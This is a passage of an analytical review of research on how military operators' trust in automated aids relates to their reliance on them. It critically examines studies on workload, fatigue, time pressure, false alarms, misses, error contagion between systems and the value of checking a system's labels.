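Social psychologists had a similar problem decades ago, when they found that general attitudes often predicted behaviour badly. Fishbein and Ajzen argued in the 1970s that an attitude predicts an act best when both concern the same action, target, context and time. In a well-known study by Davidson and Jaccard (1979), women's attitudes to birth control in general correlated only .08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years, while their attitudes to using the pill during those two years correlated .57.

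A question about trusting computers in general does not match the decision to fire on a track in action, target, context or time. Fields's questionnaire on situational trust covered computers in command and control, so it at least matched the context. That may be why situational trust came closer than dispositional trust to predicting behaviour, although he could not show that their effects differed. A question about firing on this system's "hostile" labels tonight, without checking them, would match in all four respects. By the same reasoning, general trust might predict how much someone relies on machines over years of banking, driving and navigation, even if it predicts almost nothing about how they respond to a single label.

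*Adjust for Trust*, a 2025 paper on AI assistance, seems to strongly support the idea that people's trust in an AI predicts whether they act on its advice. Participants repeatedly rated their trust in an AI assistant, and the researchers compared each rating with what the person did next. Correlations between trust and switching to the AI's advice were between .80 and .95. Participants were also more likely to accept wrong advice when their trust was high and to reject correct advice when it was low.

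But these figures are not comparable with Patton's .15, because the researchers grouped the decisions by trust level and correlated the averages. Suppose that 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent of people accept the advice at five evenly spaced, rising levels of trust. The averages lie on a straight line, so they correlate perfectly with trust, but knowing one person's trust would still be little help in predicting what they will do.

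Even a very specific trust rating doesn't measure how much operators trust themselves. An officer may doubt a label but accept it because they doubt their own reading of the radar even more. In two of Patton's experiments, one set in a warehouse and the other about detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, proposed that trust influences reliance only if the operator clearly has a choice and faces some risk.

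### General trust may matter most at first

People who have never used a system have no specific attitude to it, so they may have to rely on their general trust in machines. Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed 127 studies, suggest that experience can then change this initial trust. This is compatible with Fishbein and Ajzen's principle, since a general attitude may be the closest match available at first.

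*Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (Merritt and Ilgen, 2008), one of the best-known studies on this question, found that people's general tendency to trust machines helped to predict when they used an automated aid, in combination with the machine's own characteristics. In the study, 255 students used the aid to look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage and answered the same six questions about trust at different times. The earlier and later answers were related to other variables in different ways, so Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the earlier answers reflected the students' disposition and the later ones reflected their history with the machine.

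This result is more positive than Fields's or Ranes and colleagues', and it comes from a much larger group. Fields's officers were new to his simulator, so any effect of general trust should have had a good chance of showing. However, the experimenters had told the drone operators that the system was 100 percent accurate. The operators therefore had specific information about the system before they saw their first track, which may have reduced the influence of their general trust in machines.

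### Knowledge of AI and military training

People also differ in how much they know about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own country's or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The recommendation was right half the time.

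Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. They estimated that people with the lowest score changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent in the middle of the index and 16 percent at the top. They compared this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

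The rise is better supported than the fall, because three-quarters of participants scored below about .31 on the index and the model's coefficients put the peak at about .42. For most people, the model therefore implies that more background went with more switching. The unadjusted rates peaked earlier, near the average score of .23. The 16 percent figure also appears to be for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At .86, the highest score in the sample, the model gives about 19 percent, almost the same as at the bottom of the index.

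Switching more often is also not necessarily over-reliance. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Those who got none right in practice later switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right.

The results for general trust in AI are hard to interpret. Horowitz and Kahn measured this trust with seven statements, including "I find artificial intelligence sinister", and reported that people who trusted AI more relied on it more. Yet the coefficient for attitude to AI is negative in all four of their models of switching after AI advice. They do not make clear whether a higher score means a more favourable attitude. If it does, people with a more favourable attitude switched less.

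They also found that general trust affected how people used information about the particular system. Participants with above-average trust switched more often when they heard that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training" than when they heard that its testing was still under way. The description mattered less to those with below-average trust.

The experiment offers little evidence about culture, even though it covered nine countries, because the models adjusted for differences between countries instead of explaining them. The research on Mexican and US citizens that Hobbs and Li cite was about trust, so it does not show that crews from different cultures would behave differently at a console.

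*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that two groups with nearly the same general trust in AI differed in how often they followed its wrong advice. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, did the same aircraft task. The study compared them with 702 of the original civilian participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On a scale from 0 to 1, general trust in AI averaged .61 for the cadets and .59 for the civilians. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of the easier trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those are percentages of all such trials, including the ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time and civilians 18 percent, after adjusting for other differences. Neither general beliefs about AI nor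 AI background significantly predicted who followed the wrong advice.

Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4 percent of trials compared with 45.1 percent. This comparison may mean little, because it covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as there would be if it included every easier trial with AI advice. In that case, it would count cadets as rejecting correct advice even when the AI had agreed with their first answer and they had kept it.

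Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent. They took part three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more familiar. They also attended a US academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

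The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the AI or human analyst had undergone extensive testing and training as when told it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference among the civilians.

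## Does a heavy workload make operators accept information they distrust?

Operators in Fields's drone experiment told him they had been too busy to check the computer's labels. Mark Daly, who like Fields wrote his master's thesis under David Biros, tested this explanation in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002) by varying participants' workload. He found that busier participants accepted many more recommendations from a system they had reason to doubt, although they trusted it no more than the others did.

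### Daly's experiment

Forty people took part, two or three at a time. Most were officers studying at the Air Force Institute of Technology, and seven were officer cadets. They used a training simulator for AWACS weapons directors, who direct fighters from the radar aircraft. None of the participants had done that job. They had to defend Malta against hostile aircraft from the neighbouring island of Gozo.

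The software recommended which aircraft to send against which target. Participants could accept a recommendation or give orders by hand. Daly measured reliance as the share of recommendations each participant accepted.

Half of the participants had a light workload, and the other half had about two and a half times as many aircraft to handle, counting their own and the enemy's. Within each half, ten people read in their briefing that an enemy had attacked the system and seemed to have targeted its recommendations. The briefing added that tests showed the recommendations to be about 15 percent less effective and reliable. The other ten read that all systems were running.

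Participants rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 6, once after training and again after the simulation. They read the briefing between the two ratings.

| Group (ten people each) | Trust before briefing | Trust after simulation | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, low load | 4.99 | 4.72 | 82% |
| No warning, high load | 5.00 | 4.90 | 84% |
| Warning, low load | 5.29 | 3.54 | 42% |
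| Warning, high load | 4.93 | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning lowered both trust and acceptance, but it lowered acceptance only about half as much among participants with a heavy workload. Warned participants accepted 42 percent of recommendations under a light load and 62 percent under a heavy one, even though trust was, if anything, slightly lower in the busier group.

Daly had so few participants that it could have missed a small rise in trust, of up to nearly half a point. But judging by how trust and acceptance varied together among the less busy participants, a half-point rise in trust would account for only 6 or 7 of the 20 percentage points by which acceptance rose, so most of that increase must have come from something else.

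These participants averaged near 3.5 on Daly's scale, where 3 meant "disagree" and 4 meant "agree", which suggests doubt more than outright distrust.

### How firm is the result?

Daly compared every pair of groups, using a method that requires a larger difference for significance when there are more comparisons. The two groups with the warning differed by 19.9 percentage points, above the required 17.5. One person in the low-load group accepted no recommendations. Without that person, the difference would be about 15 points and would just miss the threshold. There is no good reason to exclude someone who doubted the system and acted accordingly, but the result is fragile because its significance depends on one person.

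Daly also concluded that workload matters when trust is low but not when it is high. That conclusion requires a test of whether the effect of load differed between people who had the warning (20 points) and those who did not (2 points). He did not report one, but his figures give a p-value of about .055. The people without the warning were also already accepting more than 80 percent of recommendations, which left little room for a heavy load to raise the figure.

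Across all 40 participants, trust after the simulation correlated .68 with acceptance. That is far above the average of .15 that Patton found across many experiments, but much of the correlation comes from combining the four groups. The warning lowered both trust and acceptance, so the two would correlate across the whole sample even if more trusting people accepted no more recommendations than others in their group.

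Daly's appendix lists each participant's scores, so the differences between groups can be removed. This lowers the correlation to about .45. It is about .64 among people with a light workload and only .08 among those with a heavy one. This suggests that people with a light workload acted on their trust or doubt, while busy people accepted recommendations largely regardless of either. Daly had predicted something close to this, but the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance (p is between about .06 and .10, depending on the test).

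His trust questionnaire also partly measured behaviour. One statement was "I was willing to accept the agent's recommendations during risky situations", and people who had just accepted many recommendations would naturally agree with it. This may not have distorted the results much, because among the 20 people who had no warning, trust measured before the simulation correlated with acceptance about as strongly as trust measured afterwards (about .3 for both).

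*The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection*, a 2004 journal article by Biros, Daly and Gunsch, found that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher, according to Pearson and colleagues. The article appears to describe the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

### Accepting recommendations took less work

In Daly's simulator, directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and careful positioning. Accepting a recommendation took one click, and a single menu command accepted all the current recommendations. Participants with few aircraft had time to ignore the recommendations and do the work themselves, but those with many may have been able to keep up only by accepting them.

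Operators with a heavy workload might sensibly accept more recommendations without trusting them more. Suppose an order given by hand takes ten seconds and is good 90 percent of the time, while accepting a recommendation takes two seconds and gives a good order 75 percent of the time. If five aircraft need orders each minute, working by hand produces 4.5 good orders on average and accepting recommendations produces 3.75. With 20 aircraft, the operator has time to direct only six by hand, which produces 5.4 good orders on average, while accepting all 20 recommendations produces 15.

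The menu command also makes Daly's measure of reliance harder to interpret, because it let people accept several recommendations in one decision, perhaps without looking at each. The simulator recorded whether people accepted recommendations one at a time or together, but Daly did not report how often they did either.

Daly had wanted to manipulate the information during the simulation, but his computers were not powerful enough, so the recommendations never got worse and the warning was the only sign of an attack. His experiment therefore shows that busy people accepted more advice that they had been given reason to doubt, but not that they accepted more bad advice.

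Even if the warning had been true, accepting the recommendations might have been the better choice. Daly told participants in training slides that inexperienced weapons directors who used the recommendations scored as well as experienced ones. Advice that was 15 percent worse might still have been better than a beginner's own judgement. If so, the participants with a light workload who turned down 58 percent of the recommendations were relying on the system too little. The simulator recorded scores that could have helped show which group chose better, but Daly did not report them.

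He nevertheless warned that a heavy workload could lead to "overuse" of unreliable automation. That danger is more serious when operators are deciding whether to fire. A poor recommendation in Daly's simulation might send a fighter to the wrong place, but a false "hostile" label can get a friendly crew killed, and a busy operator will find it harder to check whether the label is right.

### Does workload also reduce trust?

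Pearson and colleagues had students choose a route for a military convoy. Those who reported a higher workload trusted the computer map less (standardised coefficient −.23), which seems at first to contradict Daly. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016), apparently based on the same 126 students, reported −.25 after also accounting for perceived risk.

The two findings are compatible because trust and reliance are different. Daly found that workload affected reliance, while Pearson and colleagues found that workload was linked to trust but not significantly linked to the route students chose. Daly found no clear effect of workload on trust, but his experiment was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one Pearson and colleagues found.

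The distinction does not explain why a heavier workload went with more reliance in one experiment but not in the other, but the effort involved may. Daly's software reduced participants' work, whereas the map gave the students more to study, and they could follow the intelligence officer's advice just as easily. Pearson and colleagues suggested that judging whether an automated tool is trustworthy can be too much work for a busy person.

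Their evidence that workload lowers trust is weak, however. All the students did the same task, so the researchers were comparing how hard it felt, and distrusting the map may have made the choice feel harder. The answers to the workload questions also agreed poorly with one another (their internal consistency was .49, and researchers usually look for at least .7).

The researchers may even have mixed up the scores for workload and perceived risk. They measured perceived risk with one question on a five-point scale, but the coefficients in both papers imply that the scores analysed as "risk" had a standard deviation of about 1.8. That would require nearly everyone to choose one extreme or the other. The scores analysed as "workload" had a much more plausible standard deviation of about 1.1, and *In Automation We Trust?* lists almost exactly that figure for perceived risk. If the researchers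 did swap the two, the students who trusted the map less were those who saw more risk.

### Time pressure

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied the effect of having very little time for one task, rather than having many tasks. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had five minutes to assign cruise missiles to missions. Participants could assign the missiles by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The researchers told them that the computer's plan would be workable but probably not the best.

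Each person did the task twice. In one version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving a minute and a half to change the plan. The odds of making more requests to the computer were about twice as high in this version (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Before the new orders arrived, requests did not differ significantly between the two versions.

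Time pressure is only one possible reason participants made more requests for help. The new orders also gave them a second planning problem to ask about, so they might have made more requests even with ten minutes left. A better test would have given everyone the same new orders but varied the time remaining.

The participants' comments also show that time pressure can make people rely less on the computer. Several said afterwards that they should have used the computer after the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use an unfamiliar method that the researchers had described as imperfect, and some felt that learning about it was not worth the effort.

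One participant who trusted the computer's plan to be "good enough" used it after the orders changed, altered two missile assignments, and got the best score in the high-pressure version. Boussemart and colleagues did not measure trust with a questionnaire, so they could not test whether trust generally made people more likely to ask for help.

### Fatigue

Tired operators might accept what a machine tells them to save effort, or they might lose patience with its mistakes. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Wilson, Long and colleagues, found some signs of this impatience among 22 US Army drone operators. The operators flew an hour-long simulated mission in the evening, after a duty day that typically began at about 5:30 a.m. A system alerted them to possible enemy vehicles, and they had to confirm whether the vehicles were there. Its alerts were 90 percent accurate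 for half of the operators and 70 percent accurate for the rest.

Operators trusted the more accurate system more, and the difference in trust grew with the fatigue they reported, from 0.4 points at low fatigue to 1.4 at medium and 5.0 at high. Wilson and colleagues concluded that tired operators gave more weight to the system's accuracy when deciding how much to trust it.

This is weak evidence. The researchers divided 22 people into six groups by fatigue and accuracy, an average of fewer than four per group. They did not say which trust measure produced these gaps, and their two main trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the accurate and inaccurate systems. They also used fatigue ratings taken after the mission, so a frustrating system may have made some operators feel more tired. They recorded how operators used the system but reported no results for reliance.

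Wilson and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) found that sleep-deprived people were more sensitive to a decision aid's failures. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) found that people controlling several simulated drones became less dependent on unreliable automation as they grew tired.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, measured trust and reliance while keeping people awake. They analysed data from 36 active-duty military personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. Each person searched four times, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three of the searches, including both overnight ones, software circled possible targets and the operator accepted or rejected each one.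 The software was equally accurate throughout.

| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Correct cues accepted | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |

The operators' trust fell, but their acceptance of cues did not clearly change. For correct cues, the data favoured no change by nearly ten to one. For wrong cues, the data supported a change and no change equally. The data therefore do not show that these operators accepted more wrong cues as they grew tired, though a modest change remains possible.

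Effort may again help to explain why this result differs from Daly's. Accepting a cue was about as quick as rejecting it, since each took two clicks, though operators could save effort by inspecting the images less carefully. They also had up to three hours for a search that usually took less than two.

Fatigue did make operators worse at judging their own answers. Their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 out of 5, while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same. The navy uses operators' confidence ratings when deciding what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected threat. A tired operator could therefore mislead commanders by sounding surer of wrong cues, even without accepting more of them.

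Operators may have trusted the software less by the final search mainly because they had seen it make many more mistakes, though they were also more tired. Smith and colleagues had no rested group that used the software equally often, so they could not separate the effect of lost sleep from that of repeated errors.

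## How do a system's errors change later reliance on it?

Learned trust usually drops after an error and recovers more slowly than it fell. Smith and colleagues kept sonar operators awake overnight and found that they trusted their software less by the final search, perhaps because they had seen it make so many mistakes. What operators do next also depends on whether the system raised a false alarm or missed a threat, and on whether they noticed the error.

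### Trust falls faster than it rises

Muir and Moray ran two early experiments on learned trust, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists one attempt to replicate the study, recorded as failed, so these results are not secure by themselves.

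Errors also lowered trust in Lee and Moray's experiment with a simulated juice plant. After ten practice trials, participants completed 50 experimental trials, and a pump failed to respond properly in two of them. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as a function of trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and any fault. Because earlier trust carries over in this model, one fault can keep trust lower even after the pump is working again.

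People don't necessarily stop using a machine when they trust it less. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes four more experiments with a simulated plant, in which Lee and Moray found, as Patton later did, that use depended on trust relative to self-confidence. An operator may therefore keep using a system after an error if working by hand still seems worse.

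An experiment with two faults in 50 trials reveals little about systems that make errors often. Yang and colleagues gave 75 adults a memory test with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Participants knew the aid was imperfect but not how accurate it was. They studied 150 pictures, then saw 40 pairs and had to pick the picture they had seen before. For each pair they gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

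| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. At that ratio, trust would hold steady if the aid were right about three-quarters of the time. Final trust averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70 percent of the time, 74 for the one at 80 percent and 82 for the one at 90 percent.

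Reacting more strongly to an aid's errors than to its correct answers can be rational, although Yang and colleagues describe people's adjustments as only partly rational. Suppose someone has seen an aid get eight out of ten answers right, and so estimates its accuracy at 80 percent. Another right answer raises the estimate to 82 percent (nine out of 11), while a wrong one lowers it to 73 percent (eight out of 11). The wrong answer changes the estimate four times as much because it was less expected. Overall, the participants did not overreact to errors by this standard.

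People's general trust in machines was also still related to their trust in the aid after all 40 trials, so experience had not replaced their initial disposition, at least in the half hour or so that the experiment lasted. A ten-point difference in general trust went with a 4.5-point difference in final trust in the aid, while a ten-point difference in the aid's accuracy went with a 13-point difference.

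These are all changes in trust, and Yang and colleagues did not report how often people followed the advice as their trust changed. Reliance may change less than trust, as Patton and Wickens found when automation became more reliable.

### Do people judge the system by the outcome?

Suppose two operators each see a friendly aircraft falsely labelled "hostile". One holds fire and the other shoots it down. Both have learned that the system can produce a false label, but the second operator may lose much more trust in it. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by how good it was at the time. It could make a crew learn too little from a near miss.

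Yang and colleagues reported outcome bias in an experiment. When participants first answered correctly and then received wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right (p = .01). When they first answered incorrectly and then received correct advice, whether their final answer was right made no significant difference to their trust.

The evidence for outcome bias is weaker than it looks. There were only two pictures to choose from, so a participant who started with the right answer and received wrong advice could end up wrong only by following that advice. The comparison is therefore between people who had just followed bad advice and people who had just rejected it. Those who rejected it may already have suspected it was wrong, so the feedback may have surprised them less. A better test would vary the outcome by chance among people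 who had all followed the same advice.

The evidence was clearer that people compared the aid with themselves. Correct advice raised their trust by 1.9 points when their own first answer had been wrong, but by only 1.2 points when it had been right. This is understandable, because advice is more useful to someone who would otherwise have made a mistake.

### A sensitive detector of rare threats is usually wrong when it gives an alert

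Detection software gives an alert when the evidence for a threat passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Designers usually set it low when a miss could be disastrous, as with naval mines.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) used simulated mine-detection software with two detection thresholds. At the higher threshold, the software detected 78 percent of mines and gave false alarms on 12 percent of images without mines. At the lower threshold, the figures were 90 percent and 24 percent. Suppose a navy used these thresholds on 10,000 sonar images, of which only 100 contained a mine.

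| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mines detected | 78 | 90 |
| Mines missed | 22 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,188 | 2,376 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Chance that there is no mine if there is no alert | 99.7% | 99.9% |

With the lower threshold, the software finds 12 more mines but also raises 1,188 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra mine. About 26 of every 27 alerts are wrong because far more images lack mines than contain them, not because the software is bad.

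Operators who keep seeing false alarms may start ignoring alerts, including correct ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Some of this caution is sensible, since an alert with a 4 percent chance of being right is seldom enough reason to fire. But treating such an alert as worthless is a mistake, because a threat is over three times as likely after the alert as before it, which could justify a closer look.

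Misses have a different effect, because an operator who learns that the software overlooks threats has reason to keep searching when there is no alert, but no reason to doubt the alerts it gives. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, in which 68 people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. People acted on alerts less often when the aid was prone to false alarms, and were less willing to assume that no alert meant no danger when it was prone to misses.

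Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, and both lowered trust by similar amounts. So people can lose a similar amount of trust but change their behaviour in different ways. A questionnaire might show that an air-defence crew trusted its radar less, but not whether the crew would now hesitate over "hostile" labels or search more carefully for aircraft the radar had missed.

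### Changing the false-alarm rate did not clearly change trust

Knocton and colleagues asked how people would respond if mine-detection software gave more false alarms but was right just as often overall. They recruited 70 people at Dalhousie University in Canada who were new to mine detection. The software drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. Each participant searched 100 images with the software at each of two threshold settings, in varying order, and two sets of 50 images without help. The software was correct on 83 percent of images at both settings, because fewer misses offset the extra false alarms at the lower threshold. The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use and what its false-alarm rate was.

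The setting had no significant effect on trust. The paper nevertheless concludes that false alarms reduced trust among people who had not been told the rate, which the reported results do not support. The participants may not have noticed the change, since they got no feedback on their answers outside the training round and a beginner can't easily tell a false alarm from a mine that is hard to see.

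Participants who had not heard the rate became slightly more willing to report a mine when a lower alert threshold made the software give more false alarms. Their measure of caution fell from 1.12 to 1.01, while that of the informed participants barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. Knocton and colleagues suggested automation bias as a possible reason, but the uninformed participants would also have reported more mines if they gave alerts the same weight at both thresholds, because the lower one produced more alerts. The informed participants seem to have given each alert less weight at the lower threshold, which was reasonable because alerts were right 79 percent of the time there, compared with 87 percent at the higher threshold.

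The informed participants also trusted the software more (p = .040), even though the briefing exaggerated its false alarms. According to the script, false alarms would occur on 24 or 12 percent "of the trials", but those rates applied only to the half of the images without mines, so the true figures were 12 and 6 percent of all trials. Hearing about errors in advance may have made the software seem more predictable, or the researchers more honest.

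The software did not help much. Participants were right on 81 percent of images at the higher threshold and 82 percent at the lower one, compared with 84 percent in their second round without the software. They were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects with the lower threshold than in that unaided round.

The experiment was a poor test of the cry-wolf effect because half of the images contained mines. Alerts were usually right at both settings, so participants never had a real operator's experience of searching for hours and finding that nearly every alert is false.

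### Wrong advice does more harm when it is rare

Operators have good reason to rely more on a system that makes fewer errors, but they are then less prepared for the errors that remain. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a study of this by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). In a simulated command task, participants used a map of enemy and friendly units to identify the most dangerous enemy and choose a friendly unit to attack it.

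The computer helped in one of four ways. It could list possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and leave the decision entirely to the participant. Alternatively, it could rank all the pairings, offer the best three, or recommend one. Its advice was right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

Correct advice helped participants choose more accurately, most of all when the computer recommended a single pairing. Correct rankings and recommendations also made them significantly faster. Wrong advice drastically reduced accuracy with all three formats that ranked or recommended pairings, but not with the plain list of facts. The drop was especially large for the system that was right 80 percent of the time.

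Parasuraman and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to operators uncritically following an aid that is seldom wrong. That is plausible, since participants had the map in front of them and could have noticed a bad recommendation. But, as with Dzindolet and colleagues' camouflage detector, a drop in accuracy when the advice is wrong does not prove over-reliance. An operator who is right 70 percent of the time when working alone does better overall by always following an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, despite being wrong whenever the aid is wrong. The same operator should ignore an aid that is right only 60 percent of the time, and so would lose nothing when it made a mistake. To show over-reliance, a study would need evidence that people could have caught some of the aid's errors without giving up too much of its benefit.

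In an earlier experiment more directly relevant to air defence (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), participants identified and engaged aircraft with help from an imperfect system that either gave facts about each aircraft or recommended an identity for it. The system's errors did more harm when it recommended an identity. A "hostile" label is much more like a recommended identity than a set of facts, so operators may be especially vulnerable when it is wrong.

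Automation errors also affect professionals. In Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. After using the imperfect version, they also felt more confident about working without automation. Their performance tended to be worse with automation prone to misses than with automation prone to false alarms, though the difference was marginal.

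### People often fail to notice rare errors

Errors can lower trust only if people notice them. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67 percent identified the false alarm. Trust fell among people who noticed the errors and rose among those who did not.

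An operator who trusts a system may watch it less closely, miss its errors, and then trust it even more because it seems to have made none. Consistent with this, Patton found that people who trusted automation more tended to look at it less. Sibley and colleagues, who also tracked eye movements, found that people who caught the errors looked at the central sensor feed longer and returned to it more often. Catching rare errors therefore takes continuous attention, which a busy console operator may not have.

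The difference between the two detection rates may also help explain why false alarms have a reputation for damaging trust more than misses do. An operator can examine a false alarm on the screen, but a miss leaves nothing to notice. When Jackson and colleagues made the two equally noticeable, the difference in trust largely disappeared. Sibley and colleagues, however, included only one error of each kind, so they could not separate the effect of error type from the effect of how noticeable those particular errors were.

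A gradual decline is harder still to detect. If a system's accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent, the system makes an average of three errors in every 20 labels instead of two. Even someone who learned whether each label was correct would need roughly 300 labels to have a good chance of detecting the change. Air-defence crews may see many labels without finding out which were wrong.

### Does distrust spread from one machine to another?

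Crews often use several automated systems at once, so a fault in one may affect how they treat the rest. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of that component, but not to other components. Keller and Rice later found that distrust spread more. As Mator and Piper explain in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered people's trust in aids that were working well. Researchers call this the contagion effect or the pull-down effect.

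In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested whether the pull-down effect also occurs among experienced military operators. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 13 current and retired fighter pilots each flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator, accompanied by four drones. In four of the missions, one drone made an error. It lagged behind in the formation and then corrected itself, according to Mator and Piper. If the pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one of the four drones to attack an important target on the ground.

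The faulty drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other three. The researchers also varied whether the drones were all of one type or of two, because pilots might find it easier to keep trusting drones of a different type from the faulty one. This made no detectable difference.

The result suggests that experienced pilots can blame one machine without blaming the others, but 13 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate loss of trust in the others. The error was also mild. A drone that briefly falls out of formation gives pilots little reason to doubt whether another can hit a target, and a more serious failure might have made them distrust the other drones more. The pilots' choice of drone could not show a general loss of trust either, because a pilot who doubted all four still had to pick one. Lyons told Dolan that the findings need replication.

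Operators are sometimes right to extend their distrust from one system to others, depending on what caused the error. If software that every battery uses produces a false "hostile" label, each crew has reason to doubt its own labels, even if it has never seen a false one. A false label caused by a damaged radar is little reason to doubt other radars. A crew at a console may have no way of knowing the cause.

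## When do operators use an option to check?

An operator who doubts a label can sometimes check it before acting. In experiments, people usually check when checking takes a click or a few seconds, even if an alarm is probably false. They check much less when they have other work to do at the same time. Acting without checking is not always a mistake, because an aircraft keeps approaching while the operator waits for an answer.

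### What a check costs

An operator can check a label by looking at the raw data behind it, such as an aircraft's speed and height or a sonar image. This requires nobody's help, but the operator has to stop watching other tracks and must know how to read the data. A second sensor, such as a radar at another site, can supply evidence that the first one lacks, provided it covers the same airspace. The operator can also ask another person, such as a controller on an AWACS aircraft. That person interprets the evidence, but the operator has to send a message and keep watching the aircraft while waiting for the reply.

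The penalty, time and effort involved in checking have varied widely between experiments. In Fields's experiment, drone operators lost points for each message they sent to AWACS and also had to wait. In other experiments, participants could see more about a recommendation with one click, or had to give up 8 to 14 seconds of other work. A low rate of checking is hard to interpret without knowing these conditions, because someone who skips a one-click check has much less excuse than someone who skips a slow one.

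### Two sources can share the same error

A second source is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose that 10 percent of the aircraft a system labels "hostile" are really friendly, and that a second source identifies any aircraft correctly 90 percent of the time. If the two sources err independently and both label an aircraft hostile, the chance that it is friendly falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If the second source repeats the first one's data, the chance stays at 10 percent, however many times the operator checks it.

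Most real cases probably lie in between. If half of the false labels come from a fault that causes the same error in both sources, agreement between them lowers the chance that the label is false only to about 6 percent. An operator who assumed the sources were independent would underestimate that chance by a factor of about five.

Independent sources can also disagree. In the same example, if the second source identifies the aircraft as friendly, the chance that it is friendly is exactly 50 percent. The operator has spent time on a check and now has good reason to hold fire, but still doesn't know whether the aircraft is friendly.

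In Fields's missile experiment, comparing symbols with messages was worthless as a check because he had falsified both. His drone operators had a much better check because they could ask AWACS, and an experimenter who knew the truth gave the replies. In a real attack, a reply sent over the compromised network might also be false. Asking a neighbouring crew would be no more help if its display showed the same track from the same radar.

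### When was it worth asking AWACS?

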